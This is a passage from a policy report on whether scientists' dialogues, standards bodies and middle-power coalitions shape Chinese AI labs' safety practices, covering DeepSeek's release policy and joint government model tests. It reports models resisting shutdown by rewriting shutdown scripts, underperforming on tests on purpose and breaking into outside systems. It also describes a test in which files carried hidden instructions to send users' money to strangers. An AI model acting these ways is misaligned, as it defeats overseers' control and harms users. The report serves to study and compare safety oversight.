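Britain could ask for more from companies than from governments, as it did in Seoul. Z.ai already says it lets outsiders assess its models, so it might agree to publish their findings and the threshold they used. Britain could also name a body to check whether each company had met its deadline and to publish the results, which would at least make a missed deadline more embarrassing.

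If Z.ai then published a framework just before the deadline, and Chinese labs that had not signed published none, Britain would have better evidence of influence than any summit has produced so far. The evidence would be stronger if Z.ai later held back a model for crossing the published threshold.

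## Do Chinese scientists' safety statements change what labs do?

The Chinese government declined in Seoul to help define severe AI risks. But since 2023, some of China's best-known scientists have met foreign colleagues at a series of dialogues and agreed on which AI systems nobody should build and what developers should check before releasing a model.

These scientists do not decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model, so someone has to bring their ideas into a lab. The one fairly good example so far is the safety policy DeepSeek published in December 2026, which draws on a framework by two Chinese organisations whose leaders also help run one of the dialogues. It is much less clear whether DeepSeek would have adopted such a policy without the dialogues.

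### What the scientists agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are privately funded meetings of senior scientists, organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. They took place in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The participants in Shanghai included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

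At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists drew "red lines" for AI development, including that nobody should develop a system that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power or deceive its creators. In Venice that September, they discussed enforcement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that developers would have to show their national authorities that their models will not cross such lines, and states could let companies into their markets only if they met global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for emergency planning and research into ways of checking developers' claims.

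Britain and Italy were only venues for IDAIS, but Singapore's government organises a dialogue itself. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how a committee of eight wrote a draft and revised it after comments from the participants. Two of the eight, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

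The Singapore Consensus covers technical research, not policy, so it contains no red lines or demands on companies. Its main argument for cooperation is that rivals can share some safety work without losing their advantage, as competing aircraft makers do with information about accidents. It suggests the same could apply to risk thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. The resulting paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to Chinese labs because it discusses open weights at length. It estimates that the best open models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. It recommends that developers find out, before publishing weights, how dangerous a model becomes if someone deliberately retrains it to do harm. It also recommends filtering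 dangerous material out of the training data, since users can easily remove most safeguards that a developer adds later.

Xue and Zhang were also on the steering committee in 2026. The new members included Yao, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority provided four of the seven people in the secretariat.

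Hardly anyone from a Chinese frontier lab took part. The contributors in 2025 included nine people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but none from the six Chinese labs. In 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance had one contributor each, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai still had none. China's travel restrictions may be part of the reason, since DeepSeek's staff had begun handing in their passports shortly before the first meeting.

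### How a signature could reach a lab

A signer who works at a lab could raise the issue there, but there is no public sign that Alibaba or ByteDance changed a model or a release because an employee had contributed in Singapore. ByteDance had set up a new safety department by mid-October 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, but that was five months after the meeting, and a company that size has many other reasons to reorganise. Even a chief executive's support may not be enough, since Z.ai missed the deadline for the framework it had promised in Seoul.

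Scientists can also influence the people they teach. Moonshot and Z.ai both have roots at Tsinghua, so some of their staff have probably heard Xue, Zhang or Yao talk about the dangers of AI. Still, there is no documented case of a lab changing its practice because of what a signer taught its staff.

The evidence is better for scientists who advise the government. The Carnegie Endowment has traced how leading Chinese AI thinkers built the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. In July 2025 the association asked labs to make an updated version of the safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance had drawn up the previous December. The new version had slightly more on preventing severe risks and cooperating with other countries. But DeepSeek, one of the most important labs, did not make the commitments in this second round,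 according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

China's leaders seem to be listening to scientists about AI safety, but other influences matter too. In the May 2026 ChinaTalk interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a specialist says the government has put AI safety on its agenda but has not yet settled on a position. The specialist attributes this mostly to progress in the technology and partly to Chinese groups that kept raising the subject.

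Scientists who write national standards may have the most influence over labs. In spring 2026 Zhou Bowen became chair of a Chinese working group on AI safety standards. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for work on risks before they appear and for countries to recognise one another's test results. The vice-chairs come from bodies such as the police ministry's research institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute that tests AI companies' products. Two CAICT employees also contributed to the 2026 Singapore text.

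Standards could matter a great deal because Chinese labs generally treat safety as something the authorities require, not as a research goal, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This also limits what scientists can achieve through standards, because Chinese regulators still focus on keeping politically sensitive content out of chatbots' answers, and a lab can satisfy them without testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

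### Which came first?

Several Chinese documents contain ideas that also appear in the dialogues' statements. The dates show which statements could have influenced them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Scientists agree on red lines in Beijing |
| 8 September 2024 | Scientists issue the Venice statement |
| 9 September 2024 | China publishes the first version of its national AI safety framework |
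| December 2024 | A Chinese industry alliance issues safety commitments |
| April 2025 | First Singapore meeting |
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish a framework for managing severe risks |
| 15 September 2025 | Second version of the national framework |
| May 2026 | Second Singapore meeting |
| 14 September 2026 | Third version of the national framework |
| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its safety policy |

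The Venice statement can't have influenced China's first national framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which came out a day later. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, presents its framework as a way to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which predates both the Venice statement and the Beijing red lines.

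In the second version, TC260 began to warn that criminals could misuse open models to train malicious ones more easily. But its only remedy was to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from open models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this remedy unsatisfying. The Singapore scientists had not said much more about open models by then, so TC260 had little to borrow from them.

The third version is much closer to what the scientists have asked for. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. The committee wants AI to remain under human control at all times and supports work on shared international norms for catastrophic risks. It also notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy afterwards.

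To explain this concern, TC260 cites industry reports of models that edited or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse on tests, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The scientists had warned about such behaviour in 2024, but by 2026 news coverage alone could have prompted TC260's concern.

The timing of TC260's work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, is also evidence against much influence from Singapore. The scientists published a companion report on agents after the May 2026 meeting, and the third national framework has an appendix on the same subject, but TC260 had already listed agent safety among its priorities on 4 April.

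Influence can also run from China to Singapore. Concordia AI employs one of the 2026 text's three lead writers, and Zhou was already chairing the standards group by the time of the second meeting. Some of the ideas the two sides share may well have started in Beijing or Shanghai.

None of this binds a lab directly, because the national framework is guidance. The law scholar Wen Yuheng says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. If they begin to use it this way for loss of control as well as for content, Chinese labs will have a strong reason to pay attention. TC260 also counts foreign export controls among the safety risks, because a country could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

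### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its new policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Before releasing a model, DeepSeek will test what it can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek will approve the release of weights separately from the launch of a chatbot or API. Someone who downloads a model does not get the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, so the company will test any model it plans to publish without them. It then compares the model with others in each area of risk. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels:

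- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the usual safety checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek has to compare the remaining risk with its red lines, apply safeguards and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the committee approves and an internal record shows a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines.

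If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. These options are much more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and they cover the release of open weights, which foreign governments can barely control.

However, because the levels depend on what other labs have released, a model can drop a level while remaining just as useful to criminals. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 90. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval.

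DeepSeek could fairly argue that its model would add little harm if criminals can already download a slightly better one. But by that reasoning, the least careful lab in the market partly decides how careful DeepSeek has to be. Outsiders also cannot check the margin of safety at L3, because DeepSeek records it internally.

The clearest documented path from the dialogues to a lab is through Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The heads of both organisations sat on the Singapore steering committee in 2026, and people from both had contributed in 2025. DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the second version of the two organisations' framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

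The framework may not have originated in Singapore, however. The two organisations published its first version only three months after the first meeting, so they had probably already been working on it. Concordia AI had been dealing with these questions since at least Bletchley. The dialogue may have helped them improve the framework or led others to take it more seriously, but nobody involved has publicly credited it with either.

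DeepSeek could have found much the same ideas elsewhere. American labs had been publishing safety frameworks for three years. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk". The EU's code of practice singles out the same four dangers as DeepSeek, except that it adds nuclear and radiological weapons to the chemical and biological ones. DeepSeek has not signed that code, but it now has a safety document to send if the European Commission demands one.

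A Concordia AI test may have added some pressure. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The result supports DeepSeek's decision to test open models without filters. The test probably did not prompt the policy, because a company would struggle to write such a document and set up a committee in a week.

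### How the labs compare

The most detailed independent assessment of Chinese labs predates DeepSeek's policy. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

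Alibaba scored 0.87, a D-, and DeepSeek scored 0.47, an F. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. The reviewers failed both Chinese companies on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders test a model before release. Neither company had published a safety framework. Alibaba did better on present-day harms, with a C-, and the reviewers praised it for disclosing more than other companies about its models' tendency to misbehave.

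The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and Mistral came last. If a European government cited DeepSeek's grade as a reason for restrictions, it would have to explain why it did not apply them to Mistral.

The index did not cover Moonshot or MiniMax, so any comparison has to rely on less evidence for them.

| Lab | Published policy on dangerous models | Testing for dangerous abilities | Overall grade, July 2026 |
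|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Summary published in December 2026 | F on evidence up to June, now required by its policy | F |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | F on evidence up to June | D- |
| Moonshot | None known | Internal test of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities | Not graded |
| MiniMax | None by December 2025 | None known | Not graded |

Going to Singapore doesn't explain the differences in what the labs do. Alibaba had an employee among the contributors in 2026 and had signed the Chinese industry commitments, yet it had no published framework that June. DeepSeek had nobody in Singapore and did not join the second round of commitments, but has now published the most detailed policy of the four. Moonshot, which was also not in Singapore, deliberately weakened a model's hacking abilities in October. Alibaba might still publish something as a result of the May meeting, so it is a little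 early for a firm conclusion.

Concordia AI tests models regularly and can test those with open weights without the lab's permission. In its May 2026 newsletter, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control was not. In the August newsletter, it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. If these trends hold for Chinese models in particular, the labs' precautions have not kept up with what their models can do.

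### What outside graders can miss

A Chinese lab could be more careful than its grade suggests. The Future of Life Institute bases its grades mostly on published material, along with answers to a questionnaire that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not complete, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If DeepSeek had tested whether its models could help with biological weapons in early 2026 but told no one, the reviewers would have graded it as though it had not run the tests.

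Some of this unpublished work certainly exists. Labs give the Chinese regulator information about their services when they register them, and companies can sign up for safety assessments run by CAICT, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Z.ai told the institute that it had rehearsed withdrawing a model worldwide, which outsiders would not otherwise have known. An American reviewer who does not read Chinese may also miss a document that a lab has published only in Chinese, though one of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

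But silence probably explains only a small part of the low grades. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and scored 0.88, just 0.01 more than Alibaba, which did not answer it. Some of the indicators also come from tests that researchers run on the models, so a lab's reluctance to publish matters less there. AI Safety in China reports that a large Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

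If most of the unpublished work consists of checking whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects, publishing it would not improve a lab's grade for preventing catastrophes. Several people told the Asia Society that labs also test less because American restrictions leave them short of computing power. A lab that has to choose will often serve customers rather than run another safety test, so equipment and chip controls could be working against what the scientists want. However, the labs have an interest in blaming the controls, and DeepSeek promised more testing even though the controls were still in force.

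The graders also have closer ties to the dialogues than to the labs. Two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj, helped lead both Singapore meetings, and Zeng contributed to the first. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, was on both committees. The graders may be judging Chinese labs partly by how closely the labs follow recommendations that the graders helped write. This makes the grades useful for finding out whether the recommendations have spread, but less neutral as a measure of safety.

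### Slow influence or separate worlds?

People who believe in the dialogues expect them to change labs' plans gradually. Scientists would first agree on what the dangers are, then advisers and standards writers would adopt the same terms, and companies would follow when the dangers became real. The record fits this fairly well. Scientists agreed on red lines in March 2024, two Chinese organisations built a framework by July 2025, and DeepSeek referred to the framework's red lines in December 2026, 33 months after the scientists' agreement.

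The record would look much the same if the dialogues had had no effect. By 2026 models could find and exploit serious software flaws, American labs had restricted theirs, and Chinese officials were reading about AI systems that resisted being shut down. Any lab might have written a policy for those reasons alone. "Red line" is also a common phrase in Chinese politics, so its appearance in a company document is weak evidence of the dialogues' influence. DeepSeek's reference to a specific framework is stronger evidence, because the company must at least have read it.

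Sceptics add that the people who sign statements are not the people who run labs. This was plainly true in Singapore. It is also true at DeepSeek, where the ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and a professor at Tsinghua has no vote.

But the committee can invite outside experts, which gives the scientists a new way to advise the company. DeepSeek could, for example, ask someone from Shanghai AI Laboratory whether a model had crossed a red line. That person would have spent years discussing the question with foreign colleagues and would now be advising on a real release. DeepSeek has not said whom it will invite or whether it will publish their advice.

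Slow influence also becomes less useful as models improve faster. DeepSeek and its competitors released several generations of models in those 33 months, and nobody can take back the weights they published before they had a policy. If the next important idea from Singapore takes as long to reach a lab, no lab will have it until early 2029.

A host government could try to reach labs more directly by inviting the people who approve their releases. Singapore might ask DeepSeek to send the chair of its ethics committee, or ask MiniMax, which earns much of its revenue abroad, to send whoever would write the framework it lacks. Beijing would have to let them leave the country, so it may be easier to hold some of the meetings in China. Yoshua Bengio, who helps to lead the Singapore dialogue, spoke alongside Zhou and Xue at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai in July 2026.

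## Would middle powers achieve more by acting together?

MiniMax could leave any single middle power's market with little effect on its research. Losing Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada at once could do more harm, mainly by frightening investors. Several proposals therefore urge middle powers to combine their customers, suppliers or testing institutes. These countries have begun to test models together and to coordinate investigations of DeepSeek. But apart from the EU, no group has made market access depend on how safely a Chinese lab builds its models.

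### Joint tests of Chinese models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. They published the results a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it planned to release the weights.

In the first of two tests that CAISI (2026) describes, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

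In the second test, K3 attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that this success shows K3 could complete the attack under test conditions, but not how reliably it could break into real companies. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

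There is no public sign that Moonshot responded, and it went on to publish the weights. The joint test had drawn attention to the danger of hacking, so it may have contributed to Moonshot's later decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities. But Moonshot could equally have been following Z.ai's example.

Working with an ally may also make it harder for one government to withhold the results. A former State Department official says in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

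Britain tests Chinese models on its own too. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best American models released four to seven months earlier. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers then asked again.

Most other middle powers have published much less. South Korea's institute has tested 42 models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). No Korean law or arrangement gives the institute early access. The Korean science ministry says that Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia and the EU have published no government tests of commercial models.

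These governments work together on testing methods. Their institutes belong to a ten-member network that also includes Britain, the United States and Kenya, but not China. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside testers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to make tests comparable, which countries would need to do to accept each other's results.

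Nine members have also run a joint exercise without the United States (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). In one half, they gave two models tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but involved a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. According to UK AISI, the safer model behaved acceptably in at most 57% of cases in any language.

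The exercise could not put pressure on a lab, because the institutes wanted to improve their methods and did not name the models. One of the two models was probably not Chinese, since its developer did not list Mandarin among its supported languages. In an earlier exercise, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea tested models from Google and Mistral (Yoo, 2025, *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*).

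### One company, many privacy regulators

European privacy regulators tried to coordinate soon after DeepSeek's app became popular. In February 2025 their joint board widened a task force on ChatGPT to cover DeepSeek and planned a quick response team for urgent cases, according to The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025). Regulators in Italy, France, the Netherlands and Belgium had questioned the company's data collection (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek under scrutiny by European regulators*). Two weeks later, IAPP's *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* reported that several regulators said they were monitoring DeepSeek, some by waiting for news from their colleagues.

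The task force helps regulators exchange information, but it did not give DeepSeek one shared list of demands. Greece and Berlin made separate demands that spring, and DeepSeek met only Greece's. If all the regulators had offered to close their cases in return for the changes South Korea obtained, DeepSeek would have had much more to gain by agreeing.

### Building and buying together

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that countries pool computing power, agree on common purchasing standards and bargain with AI companies as a group. Chatham House thinks this works best when members face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce the group's rules. Small groups, such as the Nordic countries, may meet these conditions more easily than the EU does.

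The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build a competitive frontier model together. A good shared model would take customers from Chinese labs, but it would give those labs no reason to test their own models more carefully. The members would have to agree on who pays and where to put the computers. Computing capacity is also limited, since the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity to contribute.

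Purchasing could affect labs sooner. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Spending 0.1% of that on AI models would amount to €2 billion, more than twice MiniMax's annualised revenue in August. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let public bodies consider criteria other than price when buying cloud and AI services. Brookings doubts the draft would change many purchases. It wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to commit a fixed share of spending in areas such as telecommunications and defence, and to open these contracts to one another's companies.

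Under this Brookings plan, Chinese labs could lose contracts for hospitals or power grids. The loss might have little effect on them, because the coalition could still adapt Chinese open-weight models where it can do so securely and cheaply. The plan is meant to create a market for the members' own companies. Members could add a safety test to the purchasing rules, but they would first have to agree on one and make sure it complied with world trade rules on public contracts.

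In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) prefers small groups whose members each supply something the others need. Liu says Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, so two governments could in theory threaten China's chip supply. But this would affect Moonshot or DeepSeek only indirectly, and Liu warns against using trade this way. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea began making its own.

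### Testing as a go-between

A middle power might also offer a test that both Washington and Beijing trust, which neither could offer itself. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that AI creates an opening for go-betweens because even a model's developers cannot fully explain how it works. Buyers and governments must therefore rely on procedures such as audits and certificates, much as patients rely on drug trials without knowing exactly how a drug works.

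Chinese labs can already have their models tested in China. In July 2025 the government research institute CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and found two to be high-risk and nine medium-risk. But CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models, according to ChinAI. If Singapore tested the same models and published their names, foreign hospitals and banks would know which to avoid, and a lab with a good result could use it to win customers.

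The lab would have to let Singapore examine any model whose weights it had not published, and Beijing would have to allow it. Buyers elsewhere would also have to accept Singapore's certificate, or the lab would gain little from a good result.

Tran compares three countries that already operate between the two powers. Singapore writes rules that fit with several countries' systems, and India used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift discussion of AI towards development. South Korea delays choosing a side. It obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their factories in China, but by mid-2025 Washington was signalling that it might revoke them. None of the three cases involves certifying a frontier model for both powers, and Tran does not claim a full causal theory of how such states gain influence.

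### Conditions on frontier development

Under the most ambitious plan, middle powers would set limits on frontier development themselves. Participants in a June 2026 discussion in Ottawa considered a coalition to set safety guardrails, and some thought Canada could lead it, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026).

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out a binding agreement under which members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research outside an agreed system of checks, all members would impose the same penalties at the same time, rising from sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to self-defence. A Chinese or American lab could therefore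 lose its foreign customers and suppliers because of what it was training.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, the UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's output, so they would easily meet the first condition. But they have only about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. To meet the second condition, they would need India or several other large developing countries, many of which have more reason to want cheap Chinese models than to block them.

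*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. This would affect Chinese labs much more directly, but middle powers could not bring it about by themselves.

### Why each country would rather the others acted

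Norland, the imaginary country from earlier, wanted the Chinese lab Lantern to test whether its models could help with biological weapons. Norland and nine similar countries are now considering whether to bar their companies from using Lantern's models, including downloaded copies, until Lantern runs the test.

Norland's companies would have to switch to a more expensive American model. In AISI's hacking tests, a task cost $15.17 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 on GLM-5.2. If Norland's companies ran ten million tasks a year at those prices, they would pay an extra

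10 million × ($15.17 − $6.12) ≈ $90 million.

Suppose Norland also expects Chinese retaliation to cost its exporters $60 million, which brings the total cost of joining to $150 million. Each country that joins makes Lantern more likely to run the test. Suppose each increase in likelihood is worth $40 million to each of the ten countries, whether or not it joins, because a safer model protects them all.

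| Norland's gain or loss | The other nine restrict Lantern | The other nine do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Norland restricts Lantern | +$250 million | −$110 million |
| Norland does nothing | +$360 million | $0 |

Norland is $110 million better off doing nothing, whatever the others decide. The other nine can make the same calculation. All ten may therefore do nothing, even though each would gain $250 million if they all acted.

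### Could one large market change the calculation?

Supporters of joint action can reply that a large enough group may never have to carry out its threat. Suppose Lantern would rather run the test than lose eight of the ten countries. Once eight have joined, Lantern runs the test and their companies keep the cheap model. China may also hesitate to punish eight countries at once, so suppose the expected cost of retaliation falls to $10 million each.

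If seven others have already joined, Norland's decision determines whether the test goes ahead. Norland gets the $400 million benefit minus $10 million if it joins, and nothing if it stays out. If all nine others have joined, Norland could save $10 million by staying out, but the members could discourage this by reserving public contracts or shared computers for one another.

The first seven countries would still take a risk, since they would bear the costs if nobody followed. An agreement that takes effect only after enough countries have signed, like the one with the 20% thresholds, removes much of that risk.

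The reply depends on Lantern giving in, and the EU's experience so far is not encouraging. The AI Act already offers labs one large market with one set of rules, but no Chinese lab has signed its code of practice. Enforcement has only just begun, however. A group of middle powers might do better with Moonshot, which wants foreign hosts to pay for its models.

The two superpowers are also recruiting countries into their own groups. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia through the new World AI Cooperation Organization (Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026)). The organization began with 29 members. Washington leads a supply-chain group called Pax Silica, to which Japan, South Korea and the EU belong. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from also joining "duplicative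 initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Brookings notes that this wording could cover a middle-power coalition as well as a Chinese one. It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter.
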